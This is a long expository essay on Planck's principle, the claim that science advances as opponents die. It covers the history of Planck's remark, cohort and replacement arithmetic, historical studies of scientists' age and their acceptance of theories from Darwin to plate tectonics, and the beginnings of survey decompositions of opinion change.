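# Generational replacement and the pace of scientific and moral change

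## Planck's remark and the two ways a population changes its mind

Generational replacement is change in a population's average view that occurs as older members leave and younger members with different views take their place. Demographers and sociologists also call it cohort replacement. A population can also change through conversion, in which existing members change their minds. Most large shifts of opinion involve both, whether the population is a country changing its views on divorce or a few hundred geologists changing theirs on continental drift. Much of the research on the subject involves estimating how much each contributes.

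Planck's principle is the claim that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die, not because anyone persuades them. It is named after the German physicist Max Planck (1858–1947), whose work on heat radiation began quantum theory. For about half a century, survey researchers have asked whether moral and political attitudes change in the same way. If most change comes from replacement, its pace depends on turnover, the rate at which newcomers replace people in positions of influence, and anything that slows turnover would also slow change. Longer human lives might do this, and some writers now add AI systems that never retire or die.

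### Two passages, fifteen years apart

Planck made the remark at least twice. The version most people quote comes from the autobiography he wrote at the end of his life, which was published in Leipzig in 1948, the year after he died. Frank Gaynor's English translation followed in 1949 as *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers*. In it, Planck writes that a new truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar with ..." rather than by convincing those opponents.

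In the other passage, Planck says that innovations in science seldom win over their opponents: "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul." (Saul persecuted the early Christians before he converted and became the apostle Paul.) Instead, the opponents gradually die out, and the young know the idea from the start. Collections of quotations often run the two passages together and credit both to the autobiography, but the Saul sentence is older. It comes from an essay on the origin and effects of scientific ideas in *The Philosophy of Physics* (1936), which is also included in *The New Science*, a collection of three of Planck's books for general readers. According to the heading of the German text in his *Vorträge und Erinnerungen* (1949), Planck had already given the essay as a lecture in Berlin on 17 February 1933, to the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure, the association of German engineers. Unless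 he added the Saul sentence for print, it predates the passage in the autobiography by about fifteen years.

Planck's famous sentence is also milder in German than in English. With the verb *pflegen*, he said that a new truth does not *usually* prevail by persuasion. He wrote that its opponents gradually die out and that the rising generation is made familiar with the truth from the outset. Gaynor's English translation omits "usually" and the suggestion that someone has to familiarise the new generation with the truth.

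The practical point of the 1933 lecture concerned teaching. Right after mentioning Saul and Paul, Planck turned to the school curriculum, which he thought had to be well planned if science was to progress. He wanted schools to give pupils a thorough grounding in fewer things. He thought it extremely dangerous to introduce relativity or quantum theory in intermediate schools, where pupils would pick up exciting results without understanding them.

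The wording about funerals comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, not Planck. Garson O'Toole, who researches the origins of quotations, found that Samuelson used it in 1975 and credited Planck. O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, told the American Dialect Society's mailing list that the phrase "funeral by funeral, science progressed" is in the 1976 edition of Samuelson's textbook *Economics* but not the 1970 edition. Samuelson was writing about how long economists took to accept Keynes. His version keeps Planck's point about deaths but leaves out the one about schools.

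### The quarrel Planck had in mind

In *A Scientific Autobiography*, Planck makes the remark at the end of his account of a dispute about heat in the 1880s and 1890s, before he turns to the radiation measurements that led him to the quantum. It is therefore not a comment on the reception of quantum theory, as people often assume.

The dispute concerned the second law of thermodynamics. In his doctoral thesis of 1879, Planck had argued that some processes are strictly irreversible, so that once heat has flowed from a hot body to a cold one, no method can completely undo the flow. Most physicists of the time instead compared this flow to a weight sinking from a high place to a low one. Energetics, a school of thought led by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the mathematician Georg Helm, made that comparison a founding principle. Planck put the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach on the same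 side. If heat resembles a sinking weight, irreversibility is not essential to the second law. Temperature may also have no absolute zero, since only differences in temperature would matter, as with height.

Planck recalls that his Munich professors did not understand his thesis. Hermann von Helmholtz probably never read it, and Gustav Kirchhoff disapproved of it. Rudolf Clausius, on whose work Planck had built, did not answer his letters. When Planck later argued against men with the standing of Ostwald, Helm and Mach, he recalls, "all my sound arguments fell on deaf ears." In the 1933 lecture he blames this on his own lack of standing, saying his voice was too weak to draw attention. His complaint is about authority, which only sometimes goes with age.

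Planck's side did win, though for reasons other than his. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann treated a gas as a swarm of atoms and found a quantity, which he called H, that falls as the atoms collide. With its sign reversed, H behaves like entropy, which rises in every irreversible process. The second law then becomes a statement of probability about enormous numbers of particles. Planck compared this to two powders shaken together in a jar, which mix and do not swing back and forth between mixed and separate. He adds in the lecture that experiments towards the end of the century brought the atomic view rapid success. He judged his own contribution to the fight entirely superfluous.

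The episode fits the moral Planck drew from it rather badly. It was hardly a clash of generations, since Boltzmann, who won, was nine years older than Ostwald, who lost, and Planck was only about five years younger than Ostwald. Ostwald also changed his mind. In 1909, after new experiments had given strong evidence for atoms, he announced in the preface to his general chemistry textbook that he now accepted them. Mach, however, does seem to have held out until his death in 1916.

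Planck himself is an awkward case for his remark, because he came round to Boltzmann's method when it solved a problem of his. He admits in *A Scientific Autobiography* that he had at first been indifferent and even somewhat hostile to the atomic theory. He believed that the increase of entropy was a law without exceptions, while Boltzmann's version allowed entropy to fall now and then. With Planck's approval, his pupil Ernst Zermelo published an attack on a gap in Boltzmann's proof, and Boltzmann replied with sarcasm that Planck took to be aimed partly at him. In 1900, at forty-two, Planck had a formula for heat radiation that matched the measurements but no physical explanation for it. To find one, he adopted Boltzmann's connection between entropy and probability in the form S = k log W, where S is entropy, W the probability of a state and k a constant of nature.

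Some early work on the quantum also persuaded physicists quickly. Planck presented the radiation formula to the Berlin Physical Society on 19 October 1900. His colleague Heinrich Rubens checked it against his own measurements that night and reported agreement the next morning. Two other experimenters, Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim, at first thought they had found discrepancies, but withdrew the objection when these turned out to come from a calculation error. Physicists took far longer to grasp what the formula implied for the rest of physics, and Planck himself spent years trying to fit the quantum into classical theory before he gave up.

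Planck took an immediate interest in Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity, when he was forty-seven. The physicist James Franck, in his introduction to *The New Science*, places Planck among the very first advocates of Einstein's ideas and says that he was responsible for bringing Einstein to Berlin. Planck said relativity attracted him because he had always looked for what is absolute in nature, and the theory gives the speed of light an absolute meaning that it lacks in classical physics. So a senior scientist with strong commitments took up a revolutionary theory early because it suited those commitments. If his case is typical, a scientist's resistance would depend on how much of their earlier work and belief the new theory threatens, and age is a rather poor stand-in for that.

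None of this refutes Planck's general claim. He said "rarely", and a few episodes from one career cannot show how often something happens. From 1978 onwards, researchers tested the claim on whole communities of scientists.

### Cohorts, and the effects of age, period and birth year

Testing Planck's claim requires a more precise term than "generation". A birth cohort is a set of people born in the same span of years, say 1950 to 1954. Its membership changes only through deaths and migration, so researchers can follow it from one survey to the next. If its average view moves, its members have changed their minds, which is why survey researchers call conversion "intracohort change". Replacement is the rest of the change in the population's average view, which comes from older cohorts leaving and younger ones joining. In a scientific field, the entrants are mostly new researchers, and people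 leave by retiring or moving to another subject as well as by dying. Planck mentioned only death, but all exits count the same way in the calculation.

Suppose that a survey in 2020 finds seventy-year-olds much less favourable to some practice than thirty-year-olds. There are two quite different ways this could arise:

- An age effect is a difference due to how old people are. Perhaps people grow warier with the years, and today's thirty-year-olds will think like today's seventy-year-olds in 2060. The average then stays where it is, however many funerals take place, as long as the mix of ages stays the same.
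- A cohort effect is a difference due to when people were born. Perhaps those born in 1950 formed one view in youth and those born in 1990 another, and both keep it. The average will then shift as the older cohort dies.

A period effect, a difference due to when people answer a question, cannot show up in a single survey, because everyone answers at the same time. A war or a court case may move people of every age together, which is conversion because living people have changed their answer.

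Repeating the survey does not fully separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year, because birth year equals survey year minus age. Suppose that a view depends linearly on age A, survey year P and birth year C, as αA + πP + γC. Adding any number k to α and γ and subtracting it from π changes the prediction by k(A − P + C), which is always zero. Infinitely many combinations of ageing, events and upbringing effects therefore fit the same data equally well. To choose among them, researchers need something from outside the data, such as an assumption that growing older does not by itself alter the view. How far one trusts an estimate of replacement depends a good deal on how far one trusts that assumption.

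### How fast replacement can work

An invented example shows how replacement changes opinion. Suppose a population stays the same size and everyone lives exactly 60 years as an adult. Each year a sixtieth of the adults die and the same number of people reach adulthood. If 80 per cent of the new adults support some view, 20 per cent of those who die do, and nobody ever changes their mind, support rises each year by (80 − 20) ÷ 60, which is one percentage point. If adult life doubles to 120 years and both percentages stay the same, support rises by half a point a year.

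With E for the percentage of entrants who support the view, X for the percentage of leavers, T for the length of adult life in years and V for the net effect of conversion in points a year, the general rule is:

yearly change = (E − X) ÷ T + V

Under this rule, if adult life lasts 60 years, replacement can shift opinion by at most about 1.7 points a year, or 17 in a decade. This is because the gap between entrants and leavers cannot exceed 100 points. If opinion in such a population moves by 30 points in ten years, it is clear without a statistical model that many people must have changed their minds. Realistic gaps produce much slower change. If 60 per cent of entrants and 45 per cent of leavers hold a view, replacement raises its support by a quarter of a point a year.

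Conversion has no such limit, and even weak persuasion can match strong replacement. When half the population supports a view, a net conversion of two in every hundred opponents each year raises support by one percentage point, as much as replacing cohorts with 20 per cent support by cohorts with 80 per cent support. Few people would notice persuasion on that scale, whereas everyone can see the difference between grandparents and grandchildren. I suspect this is part of why replacement seems so obviously the main force.

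Doubling the length of adult life halves the pace of change only if the gap in support between people entering the adult population and people leaving it stays the same. Suppose instead that support among entrants has risen by half a percentage point a year for well over a century, from 20 per cent 120 years ago to 50 per cent 60 years ago and 80 per cent today. Support in the whole population then rises by half a point a year whether adult life lasts 60 years, (80 − 50) ÷ 60, or 120 years, (80 − 20) ÷ 120. But longer lives put the population further behind its newest members: average support is 65 per cent with 60-year adult lives and 50 per cent with 120-year ones. Longer lives therefore stretch out a one-time shift, but they delay a steady trend without slowing it. This assumes that longer lives don't affect entrants' views. If the young learn their views from a population with more old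 people in it, the trend among entrants might weaken, and the formula can't be used to determine whether it would.

### Where the newcomers' views come from

In his 1928 essay "The Problem of Generations", the sociologist Karl Mannheim asked what social life would be like if one generation lived forever and no other followed it. In real societies, new participants keep arriving, old ones keep disappearing, and each person sees only a limited stretch of history. The culture therefore has to pass continually to people who did not make it.

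Mannheim called what happens at that point "fresh contact." Newcomers meet the accumulated stock of ideas without having lived through the events that made them seem necessary, so they take up some and leave others. Adults can have fresh contacts too, such as when a young person leaves home or a peasant moves to the city. They may revise a great deal, but they are revising attitudes they already have. Mannheim considered the arrival of new people more radical because they have no earlier attitudes to get rid of. Through it, a society loses some of its inheritance but can also forget what is no longer useful.

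He argued that early views last because of the order in which people have experiences. First impressions come to seem the natural picture of the world, and people interpret later experiences through them, even experiences that contradict them. A twenty-year-old and a sixty-year-old who live through the same war experience it differently, because it helps form the younger person's picture of the world, while the older person fits it into one already formed. He proposed this theory of cohort effects some decades before survey data could do much to test it.

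Mannheim thought that birth year alone determines little. Young people in Germany and China around 1800 were the same age but did not form one generation, because they shared no common history. Even people who do share a history can respond to it in opposite ways, as the romantic conservatives and liberal rationalists among German youth did in the early nineteenth century. Fresh contact with the culture they inherit makes it possible for the young to select differently from it, but what they select depends on other things.

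In "The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change" (1965), the demographer Norman Ryder made this measurable by defining a cohort as people who go through the same event in the same interval. The event is usually birth, but it can also be marriage or, among scientists, a first publication. Ryder called the constant replacement of a society's members "demographic metabolism", and wrote that a society of immortals would be like a stagnant pond. He thought that societies adapt largely through this replacement. An economy that needs new skills, for example, gets them more by recruiting young workers, who have not yet committed themselves to an occupation or a way of life, than by retraining older ones.

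Ryder's claim about causes was more modest than his image of a stagnant pond. New cohorts, he wrote, "do not cause change; they permit it." Something else, such as a technology, a war or a wider school system, has to make the entrants different from the leavers. Otherwise E equals X, and replacement changes nothing, however fast it happens. The image also assumes that adults are too inflexible to adapt, which Ryder asserted more than he demonstrated. If enough adults changed their views, a society of immortals could change as fast as any other.

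### Kuhn's use of Planck

Planck's remark owes much of its fame to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who quoted it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions, and that a revolution replaces one paradigm with another. He set Planck's sentence beside a passage in which Charles Darwin expected to persuade few experienced naturalists and placed his hopes in young ones. Kuhn thought that lifelong resistance to a new paradigm breaks no rule of science. The evidence in a revolution does not amount to proof, he argued, because the two sides differ over which problems matter and what counts as solving them. He therefore disagreed with those who took such remarks as evidence that scientists are only human and will not admit a mistake.

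After quoting Planck, Kuhn wrote that some scientists, especially older ones, may resist indefinitely, but "most of them can be reached in one way or another." Readers who remember only the Planck quotation tend to miss this. Kuhn described conversions happening a few at a time until the last holdouts have died. His account is therefore mixed, with conversion accounting for most of the change and death for the rest. Samuelson nevertheless linked Kuhn's name in 1976 to the idea that science advances by funerals.

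Kuhn also observed that the people who invent new paradigms are nearly always very young or very new to the field. Mannheim's fresh contact doesn't require youth, since a forty-year-old who arrives from another subject can have it too.

Planck had a related explanation of why persuasion fails. The philosopher Michael Shaffer, in an *Introduction* to *The Philosophy of Physics*, reads him as holding that many bitter scientific controversies are about the choice of a framework, not the facts. Measurement can settle a dispute between people who share a framework, but people with different frameworks can only compare what each one leads to and how much they value it. The episodes in Planck's life fit this fairly well. Measurement could settle whether his radiation formula matched the data, and Rubens checked it in one night. The dispute over whether heat resembles a sinking weight was more about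 how to picture nature, and it went on for years, although experiments on atoms did a lot to end it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Planck's sentence combines three claims. The first is that older individuals resist new ideas more than younger ones do. The second is that most of the change in a population's views comes from generational replacement. Because Planck called the new idea a truth, he also claimed that the change is an improvement.

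Older people could well resist a new idea more than younger people do, even if generational replacement contributes little to its spread. Suppose everyone in a population starts out opposed to an idea, and half of them are under fifty. Within ten years, 60 per cent of the younger half and 30 per cent of the older half come round. The old are half as persuadable as the young, yet conversion alone has raised support to 45 per cent. Replacement could add at most 17 points in a decade.

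Replacement can also account for all of a population's change in opinion when the old are no more stubborn than the young, as would happen if everyone formed a view at twenty and kept it for life. A study that finds no link between scientists' ages and when they accepted a new theory is therefore evidence against the idea that older scientists are especially resistant, but it doesn't show how much replacement contributed. Similarly, a survey that attributes much of a change in opinion to replacement is not evidence that people become less willing to change their minds as they age.

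Showing that the change is an improvement takes different evidence. In physics, both camps can eventually consult measurements, so it is at least possible to say that the young who grew up with atoms were right. In moral questions, people dispute the standard itself, and the replacement formula gives the same result whether the people entering the population are wiser or more foolish than those leaving it. Mannheim warned in 1928 against assuming that the young are progressive and the old conservative, and pointed to the German student fraternities, which he thought less progressive than the old liberals. When Planck told the engineers in Berlin that the future lies with youth, Hitler had been chancellor for eighteen days, and National Socialists had led the national union of German students since 1931. Planck, whom Shaffer describes as a staunch critic of Nazism, can hardly have had those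 students in mind.

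## Do older scientists resist new theories? Tests from 1978 to 1995

Planck's claim that older people resist new ideas more than younger ones do is the easiest of his three claims to test. A researcher needs a list of scientists, with the year each was born and the year each accepted the new theory. Between 1978 and 1995, several researchers compiled such lists, or something close to them, for evolution, oxygen chemistry, economic history, plate tectonics and neural networks. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, while in other cases younger scientists were slightly quicker to accept the new theory or age made no difference. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers looked at different stages of the disputes.

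### Darwin's contemporaries

In *Planck's Principle*, Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) tested Darwin's prediction that young naturalists would be the ones to accept his theory. They recorded when, if ever, British scientists who had put their views in writing accepted evolution in the ten years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. They counted anyone who agreed that species evolve as accepting evolution, including the many who doubted that natural selection was the main cause.

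By 1869, 50 of the 67 scientists had accepted evolution, according to a summary in Nintil, a blog that reviews research literature. The accepters were 39.6 years old on average and the rest 48.1, a gap of 8.5 years. The sociologist Peter Messeri, who later studied geologists, puts the gap at almost ten years. Among the accepters, age was unrelated to how soon they accepted evolution.

One summary of the study gives a sample of 67 scientists, while Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, gives 78. Neither explains the difference, but the extra eleven may have died before 1869 or left opinions too vague to date. The difference has little effect on the main result, because even if none of the eleven accepted the theory, 50 of the 78 scientists (64 per cent) did.

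Age accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in acceptance. An effect of that size can still matter, though people often cite the figure as if age were irrelevant. If ages followed a bell curve and age explained the full 10 per cent, a randomly chosen holdout would be older than a randomly chosen accepter about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. That is a real tendency, but a poor basis for guessing what any particular scientist thought.

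The number of people who changed their minds is stronger evidence against Planck. Everyone in the sample was already alive when the *Origin* appeared, so nearly all who accepted evolution had converted to it. In a profession of constant size with forty-year careers, replacement could have raised acceptance by at most 25 percentage points in that decade. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, said that men of science ought to be strangled at sixty, before age hardened them against new truths, but the geologist Charles Lyell came out for evolution in print when he was about seventy.

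Diamond then ran a similar test on economic historians in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980). Cliometrics is the use of economic theory and statistics to answer historical questions. He had an economic reason to expect older scholars to be less likely to adopt it, even if they weren't stubborn. Learning a new method is an investment, and someone with ten years of work left has less time to benefit from it than someone with thirty-five.

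He classed 117 people as cliometricians or non-cliometricians, apparently taking them from the Economic History Association's 1977 directory, and said he had no special reason for stopping at the 117th. Birth year made a statistically significant difference, but again explained less than 10 per cent of the variation.

This test is weaker than the one on Darwin because it uses data from a single point in time. A thirty-year-old in 1977 had probably encountered cliometrics in graduate school, while a sixty-year-old would have had to learn it in mid-career, so part of the difference between age groups may be due to training. Diamond also measured what scholars did, and a historian can think well of statistical work without doing it. Both problems would tend to make older scholars look more resistant than they were, yet the measured effect of age was still small.

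### Who moved first

Peter Messeri's *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988) examines geologists' rapid acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that large plates of the earth's crust move slowly over the mantle. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift, but most of his colleagues rejected the idea with some hostility in the 1920s, and most geologists in the 1950s still believed that continents stayed where they were. British work on the history of the earth's magnetic field revived the idea that decade. In 1966 and 1967, evidence from the sea floor, magnetism and earthquakes persuaded many geologists, and by the early 1970s most accepted plate tectonics.

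Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who were doing relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s. For each one, he identified the year they began working on the assumption that continents move rather than stay fixed. He measured age by years in the profession and took account of each scientist's research interests and eminence.

Scientists who had accepted by 1963 that continents move were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. For those who accepted it in 1964, the gap was 23 years. The gap began to shrink in 1966, when the evidence turned opinion in favour of the theory. It then reversed, with the remaining holdouts older than the new adopters.

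Messeri had predicted this pattern. He argued that taking up a theory is risky while most colleagues regard it as heresy, because a scientist can lose publications, grants and jobs by doing so. Established scientists can withstand these losses more easily than beginners. Once the theory is respectable, the risk falls and younger scientists' greater enthusiasm begins to show.

He took the idea partly from H. Gilman McCann's *Chemistry Transformed* (1978). The book examines papers written between 1760 and 1795, when chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly released, and adopted Antoine Lavoisier's account of burning as combination with oxygen. Lavoisier expected resistance from his elders. "The human mind gets creased into a way of seeing things," he wrote, and he was pleased to see young people studying chemistry without prejudice. McCann found that younger authors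 used the oxygen theory more than older ones over the whole period. But the first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists became more likely than older ones to adopt the theory only after 1785, when large numbers were converting.

McCann also compared France and Britain. French scientists were getting younger on average during this period and British ones older, and he argued that this ageing made British scientists of every age slower to accept the new theory. If so, comparing individuals would miss part of the effect of age, since a young chemist surrounded by older phlogistonists would also be slower to change. But he compared only two countries, and they differed in much besides age. Lavoisier worked in Paris, and Joseph Priestley, the most famous defender of phlogiston, was English.

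The gaps of 19 and 23 years that Messeri found are based on a handful of people, because few scientists adopted the idea of moving continents before 1966. His evidence also comes from publications, so a young geologist who privately believed in drift but thought it unwise to say so would count as a non-adopter. His theory predicts this behaviour. The study is therefore better evidence about who was willing to commit publicly to drift than about who believed in it.

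The choice of North America may also have made the early gap larger than it would have been elsewhere. *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from the American organisation the National Center for Science Education, says that Americans were the most hostile to continental drift and Europeans less so. Few North American geologists worked on the southern hemisphere, where drift explained a good deal. In Britain, where supporting drift was less risky, one would expect young scientists to have accepted it earlier. One of the decisive ideas did come from a British research student, Fred Vine, who with his supervisor Drummond Matthews proposed in 1963 that magnetic stripes on the sea floor record its spreading.

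### Why security helps both the early adopter and the last holdout

An invented example shows how these findings fit together. Suppose a field has 50 senior and 50 junior scientists. In the early years, when the new theory is disreputable, five seniors and no juniors adopt it. After strong evidence arrives, all 50 juniors and another 35 seniors adopt it at about the same time, and the remaining ten seniors never do.

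A researcher who looks at the early years finds that adopters are older than non-adopters, as Messeri did, while one who looks at the end finds that the holdouts are older, as Hull, Tessner and Diamond did. Among the 90 who eventually adopt the theory, age has little to do with when they adopt it. Because older scientists are both the first to accept the theory and the last to hold out against it, the average effect of age over the whole episode can be close to zero even though age mattered at both ends.

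This may explain why, according to Nintil, *Planck's Principle Revisited* (Levin, Stephan and Walker, 1995) concluded that age had a small effect or none in cliometrics and plate tectonics. For plate tectonics, "none" can be right only as an average, because Messeri found large differences in opposite directions.

Job security could produce both patterns without any change in how people think as they age. A professor with a permanent post can support an unorthodox theory with little risk to their career, and can reject a newly accepted one ten years later just as safely. Young scientists are more exposed. Once most of the people who referee papers and make appointments have accepted a theory, rejecting it is about as risky for a young scientist as accepting it was before. If this is right, late refusal is partly a privilege of older scientists, and it is weaker evidence than Planck supposed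 that their minds are closed.

That is an inference from Messeri's argument, and the data don't settle it. Older scientists might resist a new theory because they have fewer working years left to benefit from learning it, as Diamond's economic argument implies, or because they have seen many exciting ideas fail. Nintil points out that even tenured professors have reason to be cautious, because the careers of their students and junior staff depend on them.

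A survey of neural-network researchers seems to contradict the idea that established scientists are drawn to risky theories. Neural networks are computing systems, loosely modelled on the brain, that learn from data. By the 1970s, critics of an early version had persuaded many scientists that the approach was a dead end, and perhaps no more than a few hundred people worldwide still worked on it. It became respectable again in the 1980s.

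For *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (1991), Rappa and Debackere surveyed researchers who had published in the field in 1988 and 1989. They received 720 replies, 38 per cent of the questionnaires delivered, and classed the earliest quarter of entrants as pioneers. They then compared 377 respondents with academic posts. Nearly 70 per cent of the pioneers in this group had been students when they entered the field, compared with about 54 per cent of later entrants. Among those who entered after graduating, pioneers were also younger, at 34.3 years compared with 37.0 for later entrants.

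Their explanation reverses Messeri's. They argue that students have no reputation to lose and that failure is a normal part of learning, while supervisors have reputations, grants and promotions at stake, and tenure doesn't protect them from their colleagues' scorn. The respondents' answers about their motives fit this explanation only loosely. Students gave less weight than graduates to the availability of funding and the cost of getting started, but their other reasons for entering were similar. Pioneers in both groups differed more clearly from later entrants. They cared more about the intellectual interest of the subject and less about leading researchers' opinions, the chance of recognition or the number of others in the field.

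The method exaggerates the share of students among the pioneers because a survey of people who are still publishing loses the older pioneers first. Someone who began at 45 in 1965 would have been 68 by 1988 and quite possibly retired, whereas someone who began at 24 would have been 47 and in mid-career. The survey also misses pioneers who gave up, who may have included many students who left a failing field.

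The two studies also looked at different people. Messeri asked which geologists already doing relevant research would change direction, while Rappa and Debackere asked who had entered the field. Perhaps students and established professors both have less to lose than the people between them, who have a reputation but no permanent post. Neither study tested this. If it is true, the assumption behind most of these tests, that willingness to take risks rises or falls steadily with age, is wrong.

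Rappa and Debackere's *Youth and scientific innovation* (1992), which *Minerva* published the following year, sets out another objection to using age at all. On this view, the important factors are ones that tend to accompany age, such as professional standing, preconceptions about method, specialised interests and membership of a school of thought. A study of a hundred people can't separate all of these from age, however carefully its author chooses the controls.

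The simple replacement formula also leaves out growth in a field's size, as neural networks illustrate. That field grew from a few hundred researchers to several thousand within about a decade. When a field grows tenfold, nine-tenths of its members are new even if nobody has left, so newcomers' views can become dominant even if none of the original members die or change their minds. This could happen in much of twentieth-century science, which was growing, although Planck wrote as if newcomers had to wait for older scientists to go.

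### The people and theories missing from the samples

Historians need something a scientist wrote to date that scientist's conversion, so their studies leave out those who never declared a view. These are probably the majority in most disputes. It is unclear which way this biases the results. The studies would overstate older scientists' resistance if young sceptics kept quiet to protect their careers while old ones complained in print, and understate it if old sceptics simply stopped publishing.

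Omitting scientists who have died creates a bias in favour of Planck's critics. A tally of who had accepted evolution by 1869 would naturally leave out someone who died in 1864 still opposed to it, the kind of opponent Planck had in mind. Studies based on a directory or a survey of active researchers have the same problem. Older opponents are the most likely to die, so leaving out the dead makes the effects of both age and generational replacement look smaller.

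Diamond faced an extreme version of the selection problem when he tried to test the acceptance of marginal utility. This idea, introduced to economics around 1871, is that a good's value depends on the benefit of one more unit of it. He used the economist George Stigler's list of accepters, who were 4 to 34 years old in 1871. He judged the test to be of questionable value because the list had few names, no older economists for comparison and no reliable dates of conversion. Everyone on it was young when the idea appeared, which is consistent with Planck's view, but a list of accepters alone can't show who rejected the idea.

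All the main tests also concern theories that were eventually accepted. If older scientists are sceptical of new ideas in general, they will seem obstinate in a sample of successful theories but wise in a sample of failures. Nintil mentions one test of a failed theory, by Diamond in 1988. In the 1960s some chemists believed they had found a new form of water, polywater, which turned out to be the result of contamination. Diamond found that young scientists were no more likely than older ones to believe in it.

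A much larger collection, which Nintil attributes to a chapter of the *Handbook of Genius*, covers 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s and almost four thousand scientists. Scientists younger than the average were 1.6 times more likely to support an innovation, and supporters and opponents differed in average age by 14.6 years. That gap is considerably larger than the one in the Darwin study, which is a reason not to treat the small studies as refuting Planck's claim about individuals.

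The average covers very different cases, however. The correlation between age and acceptance was −0.50 for Freud's psychoanalysis, which younger people favoured much more, and about zero for the nineteenth-century campaign against spontaneous generation, the idea that life arises from non-living matter. Psychoanalysis showed the clearest age difference in the collection, but psychologists have since abandoned much of what Freud taught, so the older sceptics had a reasonable case.

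### Does good evidence convert most scientists within years?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change* that Planck was wrong, and that scientists adopt new theories quickly when the arguments for them are good. Chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory within years of his giving it a proper form, and plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in a dozen years. Where acceptance was slow, he says, the theory was not yet convincing. Copernicus's sun-centred system fitted the data little better than its rivals and couldn't explain why nobody feels the earth move. It gained supporters once Kepler and Galileo had dealt with such problems.

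The historical tests support part of this. About three-quarters of the scientists in the Darwin study changed their minds within ten years, and the physicist James Trefil writes that once the data arrived, geologists abandoned the idea of a fixed earth in less than five. Generational replacement alone could not have produced either change that quickly. The holdouts also did little to delay their colleagues. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys opposed continental drift until his death in 1989, some twenty years after most of his colleagues had accepted it.

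One of Planck's own committed opponents, the English physicist James Jeans, also changed his mind. Jeans had helped derive the classical law of heat radiation, which absurdly predicts ever more energy at shorter wavelengths. He defended the classical approach by arguing that radiation at short wavelengths never reaches equilibrium. In 1910, Planck arranged current views of radiation on a spectrum, with himself in the middle and Jeans at the extreme right. Within about three years, Jeans had accepted the quantum, after Henri Poincaré proved that no theory without some such discontinuity could yield Planck's formula. Geoffrey Gorham studied the case in *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (1991). Jeans was in his mid-thirties when he converted, so his case is a better example of argument changing a scientist's mind than of older scientists being open-minded.

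How fast a scientific revolution appears depends on the dates chosen. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, quoted by Bryan Kam in Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020), said that quantum theory won final acceptance in eleven years, which would be 1911, when Jeans still rejected it. In chemistry, Hasok Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010) quotes and critically discusses the claim that the vast majority of chemists had gone over to oxygen by 1789. Chang argues for a slower transition, but other historians dispute this, partly because he pays little attention to the reasons that converts gave.

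Mercier's argument also risks being circular. If quick acceptance shows that the evidence was good and slow acceptance that it was not yet good enough, no case could count against him. A proper test would need a judgement of the evidence that doesn't depend on how the dispute ended. Plate tectonics shows how hard this would be. *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019), written by a scientist who took part in the change, reports that the community adopted the theory before anyone had demonstrated it, and while a few major observations still seemed to contradict it. Researchers put those observations aside because the theory explained so much else. Their judgement about the balance of evidence was perhaps reasonable, but they could reasonably have made it earlier or later.

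How fast the change looks also depends on the starting date. Geologists changed their minds quickly after 1966, but Wegener had published more than fifty years earlier. A critic who was forty in 1926 would have been eighty in 1966, and most of those who had fought Wegener were dead or retired before Messeri's sample begins. Replacement may therefore have contributed to the change before his study could observe it, by removing the people with the most to retract. The dates also fit an answer Mercier could give, that the critics of the 1920s had good reasons, since Wegener had no workable mechanism for moving continents and some of his claims were false, and that new measurements revived the idea.

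The same difficulty arises with Darwin. Mercier says that scientists soon accepted the heart of Darwin's ideas. This is true of the claim that species evolve, but most biologists did not accept natural selection as the main cause until the 1930s and 1940s, when work in genetics had shown how it could operate. By then, everyone who had read the *Origin* as an adult in 1859 had died, and new evidence had accumulated for seventy years while new biologists entered the field.

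## How much attitude change comes from replacement? Survey decompositions since 1972

Historians who test Planck's claim have to infer each scientist's views from their publications. Survey researchers have a fuller record of public opinion, because they have asked new random samples of people the same questions for decades. The most useful series is the General Social Survey (GSS), which a research centre at the University of Chicago has run since 1972.

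GSS interviewers question different people in each survey, usually between 1,500 and 3,000, so researchers can't tell whether any particular person changed their mind. But the interviewers also record each person's birth year, so researchers can compare how people born in 1940, for example, answered in 1980 and in 2000.

Public opinion can change because individuals change their minds or, as the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh puts it in *Where does social change come from?*, "because publics change." Many discussions overlook the second possibility. Firebaugh worked out how to separate the two with repeated surveys, and tried the method on American attitudes to the roles of men and women between 1972 and 1988.

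### Splitting a trend in two

Suppose that a birth cohort makes up a share w of the population and that a share s of its members support some view. Support in the whole population is the sum of w × s over all cohorts. If both shares change between two surveys, the cohort's contribution changes by

(w + Δw)(s + Δs) − ws = sΔw + wΔs + ΔwΔs

Summed over all cohorts, the first term is replacement, since it depends only on some cohorts shrinking while others grow. The second is conversion, and the third is the interaction between the two. In *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, Keskinturk splits the fall in American support for laws against interracial marriage this way. Replacement and conversion both contributed, in proportions that varied over time, and the interaction was negligible.

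This arithmetic runs into trouble over long periods. A cohort that reaches adulthood between the two surveys has no level of support in the first one, and a cohort that has died out has none in the second. Firebaugh's linear method gets round the problem by fitting a single regression to every respondent in every survey:

support = a + b₁ × survey year + b₂ × birth year

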